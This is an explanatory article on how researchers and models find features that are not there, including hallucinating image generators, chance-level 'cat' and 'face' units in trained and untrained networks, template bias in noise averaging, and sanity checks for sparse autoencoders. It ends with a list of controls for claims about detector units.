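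| Other animals that people saw | 129 of 2,280 | 111 of 2,280 |
| Share of all seen animals that were predicted | 28% | 55% |

The paper reports that its method far outperforms a random baseline, which found only 7% of the animals people saw. That baseline can't be right as described, because it supposedly predicted each animal by tossing a fair coin, which would find about half of them. A fairer comparison is a random method that makes as many predictions as the real one, 456 out of 2,736. It would find about 17% of the animals, or 30 of the 178 that people saw before the video, while the paper's method found 49. The method's predictions are better than chance, but about nine in ten were animals that the person had not seen.

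The video showed people the predicted animal, so their improvement afterward is not a test of prediction. It does show how easily a suggestion changes what people see in a cloud. Before the video, people reported at least one animal in 46% of responses, while the recognition systems had found none. The list of nine animals may have encouraged some of those reports.

### Extra fingers are a different error

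Generators have also been known for drawing hands with six fingers. Nobody asked for the sixth finger, as with the false astronaut, but the hand belongs in the picture and the generator has drawn it badly. Similarly, in Android Authority's test of the Pixel's zoom, a real passenger jet came out with very thin wings and an engine detached from the wing.

The two errors also differ in how common their content is in the training pictures. *Hallucination Score* mentions a definition by Aithal and colleagues of a hallucination as content outside the range of the training pictures. Six-fingered hands fit that definition because very few training photographs show them, but a well-drawn cat in a lawn does not, since many training pictures show cats, often on lawns. A filter that removed unusual content might remove the hands but would keep the cat.

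### A detector's fault or a generator's task

The toy case partly supports the idea that generators and detectors share one fault, since both can turn weak evidence into a cat. Its formula multiplies a prior by the evidence, as the calculation for a detector does, and in both the frequency of cats decides the result. The connection is more direct in the Gigapixel face and the upscalers steered by wrong tags, where a detector probably made the mistake first and the generator only drew what it was given.

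The opposing view is that a generator is supposed to draw likely content. When it starts from pure noise, it has no true picture to recover, so a cat can't be a mistake. If cats filled 90% of regions in its training pictures, a generator that drew cats in 90% of regions would be working exactly as intended. Its output is an error only when it contradicts something it was supposed to match, such as the rest of the picture, the wall in front of the camera or the patient's brain.

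The second view explains more of the failures. Each patch matched its prompt, and the error was giving every patch the same prompt. CycleGAN's output matched the target scans, as it was trained to do. In the toy case, 86% is the correct probability if cats make up 90% of the regions. If the same generator is used on photographs where cats make up only 10% of the regions, the correct probability for the same noisy value is 7%.

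However, an upscaler is sold for use on real photographs, so part of its task is to stay faithful to them. A sharp picture of a cat doesn't show the viewer that there was a 14% chance the object was a cloud. Designers also choose to use strong guidance, which pushes a generator beyond the probabilities it learned from its training pictures.

A researcher could test an upscaler for a bias towards faces by taking sharp photographs in which a few windows really contain a face, shrinking them until nobody could tell which windows do, and enlarging each one many times with different random noise. If faces appeared about as often as they did in the originals, the upscaler would be reproducing the true frequencies, and its errors would come from having to choose whether to draw a face. If they appeared ten times as often, it would be biased towards faces. Repeating the test with face detection switched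 off, where the program allows it, would show how much of that bias came from the detector.

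## Features found where there are none: the researcher's own false detections

A researcher who searches a network for a cat unit may falsely detect one because a unit scored well by chance or because the scoring method was too generous. In a classic example from brain scanning, a team in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and argues that methods for explaining neural networks have similar problems.

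### How far luck can carry the best unit

Le and colleagues reported the score of the best unit in a very large network. Luck could account for some of that score, but the design of their cat test limits how much.

Suppose that a unit's activation has nothing to do with cats. Rank the 28,409 test pictures by activation and lower the threshold past one picture at a time. Compared with always answering "no", each cat that passes adds one correct answer and each distractor removes one. Distractors outnumber cats, so the total tends to fall, and the unit can come out ahead only if several cats happen to lie near the top of the ranking. The chance that it is ever ahead by m pictures, at any threshold, is less than

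(10,000 ÷ 18,409)^m ≈ 0.543^m

For ten pictures, this is about 0.2%. The best of a million unrelated units would typically gain about 23 pictures, or 0.08 percentage points. The chance that any of the million would gain 31 is under 1%.

In the same network with random weights, the best unit scored 66.0%, classifying about 340 more pictures correctly than always answering "no" would. By the formula, a single unrelated unit has a less than one in 10⁸⁰ chance of scoring that high, so picking the best of any realistic number of units could not explain the result. Although the network had learned nothing, the unit must have responded to a real difference between the cat pictures and the distractors, such as their framing or background.

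A smaller, balanced test would protect much less against chance detections. With 50 cats and 50 distractors, the best of a million unrelated units would typically score about 76%, higher than the 2012 cat unit's score.

Luck can also inflate the score of a unit that does respond to cats. If a unit's true accuracy is 75%, its score on a test of this size varies by about 0.26 points either way. Even if a million units had that accuracy, the luckiest would score only about 1.3 points too high. Choosing the unit and threshold on half of the pictures and scoring them on the other half would remove this error. It would not remove the advantage of the unit with random weights, because both halves would contain the same difference between cats and distractors. To measure that advantage, researchers have to run the same search in an untrained network.

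### Face units in untrained networks

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) searched for face units in versions of AlexNet with random weights. They showed the networks 200 grey pictures from each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. A unit counted as face-selective if its average response to faces was significantly higher (p < 0.001) than to each of the other categories.

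The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, counting each position in the picture separately. On average, 250 of them passed. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, but this alone can't explain the result. A unit that responded equally to all the categories would have at most a one-in-2,000 chance of passing, so no more than about 22 such units would be expected to pass by chance.

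The units also passed checks that units selected by chance would probably fail. They responded more to faces than to other objects when the researchers used four new sets of faces, one of them computer-generated. Their responses dropped when the researchers scrambled the faces, or kept their texture but destroyed their overall shape. Varying the spread of the random weights between 5% and 200% of its usual value made little difference.

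Baek and colleagues also tested the 1,000 ImageNet categories and found units selective for 39 of them, including gazanias, which are daisy-like flowers. Categories whose pictures produced similar responses across the layer tended to have more such units. The researchers suggest that a simple, consistent layout, like that of a face, makes a selective unit more likely to occur by chance.

These units do respond more to faces, so the measurements aren't false, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that a network had learned about faces. Baek and colleagues suggest instead that random wiring might give newborn animals a rough preference for faces before they have seen any.

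"Face-selective" is also a weak description. It means a unit's average response to faces was higher than to five other kinds of picture. A clock face or a dinner plate might activate the unit just as strongly. The study does not report a false-alarm rate for individual units at a fixed threshold.

Training changed both the number of face units and their selectivity. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet with labels on three sets of pictures: ImageNet without its recognisable faces, ordinary ImageNet, and ImageNet with an added category of faces. Compared with those in untrained networks, face units were less selective after training on the first two sets and more selective after training on the third. Even the third set left fewer face units than before training, but the remaining units were better at telling faces from other objects.

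The network had more face units before training than after, which someone who counted them only after training would have missed. The comparison with random weights is more reassuring for the 2012 network. Its best units for faces and cats did better than always answering "no", and training accounted for almost nine-tenths of the margin in both cases.

### Bus detectors that respond to almost everything

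A unit can respond to an object more than to other things and still be a poor detector of it. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported that networks trained only to name scenes developed units that detected objects. Gale and colleagues later took 49 units from three networks, all of which the Network Dissection method had labelled "bus" detectors, and examined them using 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses.

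The table lists five of these units. Its middle columns show the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and their ratio when any activation above zero counts as a detection.

| Unit | Buses that activated it | Other pictures that activated it | Likelihood ratio | Buses in its top 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on scenes: fewest false alarms | 93.7% | 22.3% | 4.2 | 8 |
| VGG-16, trained on scenes: most buses in top 100 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 2.0 | 53 |
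| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes: best Network Dissection score | 100% | 91.4% | 1.1 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects: best Network Dissection score | 99.0% | 82.4% | 1.2 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects: most buses in top 100 | 100% | 83.4% | 1.2 | 58 |

Across all 49 units, between 22% and 97% of the pictures without a bus caused some activation. Nine of the units had no buses among their top 100 pictures.

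Zero is the lowest possible threshold, too low for a practical bus detector. Buses also activated each of these units more strongly on average than other pictures did, at about 126 versus 22 for the last unit in the table. But the likelihood ratios show that a weak activation is little evidence of a bus. If the third unit in the table is active at all, the odds that the picture contains a bus rise by only about a tenth. By the same reasoning, a cloud that slightly activates a cat unit would not be notable, because most pictures might do the same.

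For AlexNet's monarch butterfly unit, counting any activation as a detection gives a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of about 17%. At a threshold that only its top 60 photographs passed, the hit rate is 5% and the false-alarm rate is almost zero. Claims about the unit's reliability therefore need to state the threshold.

The scoring method can even change a unit's name. One common score compares a unit's average activation for a category, A, with its average for everything else, B:

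(A − B) ÷ (A + B)

For one AlexNet unit, this score was 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw". Yet among the pictures that activated the unit most strongly, the most common category was "orangutan", at 14%. A researcher who reported only one of these results could present the unit as a maypole, chainsaw or orangutan detector. A unit that responded to only one picture of a maypole would get a perfect score of 1, even though it missed every other maypole.

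Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, but they think the word implies more than these units can do. They mention a later experiment in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the corresponding category more than recognition of others. They take this result to show only that the units respond to features associated with that category, not that the units are object detectors. Such units evidently carry useful information about an object, even if no threshold makes one of them a reliable detector.

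### A template recovered from noise

Some methods of analysis put a pattern into their results that was not in the data. *Einstein from Noise* (2024) studies a well-known example. A researcher takes many pictures of pure random noise and uses a photograph of Albert Einstein as a template. The researcher shifts each noise picture to the position where it best matches the template, then averages the shifted pictures. The average looks like Einstein, although averaging the same pictures without aligning them would produce an even grey.

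To see why, suppose the template is scaled to length one and each noise picture has 10 by 10 pixels with a standard deviation of 1. The match between the template and a noise picture, calculated as for the cat unit, then averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. But the researcher tries 100 shifts and keeps the best match, which averages about 2.5 if the matches at different shifts are unrelated.

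Every shifted picture therefore contains a little of the template. Averaging preserves it because it has the same sign each time, while the rest of the noise mostly cancels out. The false Einstein gets clearer as more pictures of noise are averaged. A single shifted picture has a correlation of about 0.25 with the template, compared with about 0.93 for the average of 100 pictures and above 0.99 for the average of 10,000.

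This is a practical problem in cryo-electron microscopy, which reconstructs a molecule's shape from very noisy pictures that researchers often align to a template. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) reports that the problem played a prominent part in a dispute over the structure of an HIV molecule. The paper extends the analysis from a single alignment to repeated rounds of expectation-maximisation, a method that divides each picture among the possible shifts according to their probability.

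A weak real signal doesn't solve the problem. Yin and Ling (2026) analysed a simplified version that aligns sets of points in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*. They found that when the data are pure noise, the average keeps the template's main directions, though their relative strengths may change. For some templates, adding a real signal changes the average only in proportion to the square of the signal's strength. Halving a weak signal therefore cuts its effect to about a quarter, while the template's contribution remains.

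Clustering can create the same illusion. Suppose that a researcher starts with a cat template and a dog template that have nothing in common, and assigns each noise picture to whichever it matches better. With enough pictures, the average of the "cat" group approaches

0.56 × cat − 0.56 × dog

and the average of the "dog" group is the reverse. Using these averages as the new templates produces nearly the same groups, so repeating the process does not correct the mistake. The two groups look meaningful, but they came entirely from the templates.

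A study of cat units could make this mistake. Suppose a researcher searches thousands of cloud photographs for the patches that most activate a cat unit, then aligns and averages them. If the unit's direction resembles a cat's face, the average will too, even if no single patch does. Such an average is useful evidence about the unit. Baek and colleagues used a related method to find what their face units responded to most, adding up random light and dark blobs in proportion to each unit's response.

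The average is not reliable evidence about the clouds. The researcher could check this by repeating the procedure on noise, and on the same clouds with a dog unit. If the noise also produces a cat, or the clouds produce a dog, the animal came from the unit.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers now often look for features with sparse autoencoders instead of examining a network's own units, and use a language model to help name what they find. These methods can also return plausible results from a network that has learned nothing.

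*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple demonstration using BERT, a language network, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers looked for correlations between the network's activations and whether each review was positive. Several passed the usual significance level of 0.05. The researchers expect these to disappear after correction for the number of tests, as the salmon's brain activity would. A small classifier trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for chance wouldn't remove this effect, because random weights can preserve information about the words in a review. Comparing a trained network with a random one would show how much training added.

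Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on normal and randomised versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. For each of 100 sampled units per autoencoder, a language model read the texts that activated the unit most and wrote a description. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the unit.

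In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The test could still detect a lack of structure, since the scores fell close to chance when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the random networks, a unit typically responded to one word or a few, whereas units in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features. An autoencoder applied to a random network may therefore be describing something real, the words that the random weights passed on. As with the untrained face units, it would be a mistake to attribute these responses to training.

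Other results favour the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of score clearly distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and they found a larger gap in their smallest models than in the large ones. They also cite a chess study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because individual words already correspond to rare, meaningful concepts.

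Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders find the right features when those features are known in advance. They created 3,200 random directions, some much more common than others, and built each input from about 20 of them. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the inputs, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The three designs' bias toward common directions agrees with the earlier calculation that units come to represent the more frequent patterns.

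Even when all the directions were equally common, TopK was the only design that recovered them, finding 99.9%. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variation. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features that produced its input.

The same researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while restricting what the autoencoders could learn. In the mildest version, each unit's direction started at random and had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.88 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well at making targeted changes to the model's answers.

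That restriction still leaves room for these units to learn a great deal, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any pattern unrelated to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the variation explained by one design fell from 85% to 58%, and another design's score for targeted changes fell from more than 0.7 to about 0.6.

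But the completely frozen version matched a normal autoencoder in at least one setting of a test that picks the single best unit for a concept. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to selection, because among tens of thousands of units, some will match a concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

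None of these tests used an image network, so their numbers may not apply to images. The untrained face units suggest that image networks have a similar problem. A direct test would train a sparse autoencoder on an image network with random weights and count how many of the autoencoder's units match concepts people have marked in photographs.

### Controls for a claimed cat unit

Correcting for chance cannot decide between two explanations that fit the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem. For example, if cats were the only test pictures with two triangles above a disc, "cat" and "two triangles above a disc" would fit a unit equally well, and adding more pictures of the same kind would not help. The test has to include pictures for which the two names predict different responses.

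A claim that "this unit detects cats" therefore needs these controls:

- **New pictures.** Choose the unit and its threshold on one set of pictures, report the score on another, and state how many units the search covered.
- **Untrained networks.** Run the same search in several networks of the same design with random weights and, if possible, in one trained without cats.
- **Both error rates.** Give the hit rate and false-alarm rate at a stated threshold, and the share of responses that would be correct at a realistic base rate.
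- **The full range of activations.** Show how the unit responds to ordinary pictures, including weak responses, as well as the pictures that activate it most.
- **Lookalikes.** Test dogs, foxes, round objects with two points and cat-shaped clouds, along with scrambled and plain-colour versions.
- **Noise.** Put pure noise through any procedure that aligns, averages or clusters pictures, and repeat the procedure with a different template.
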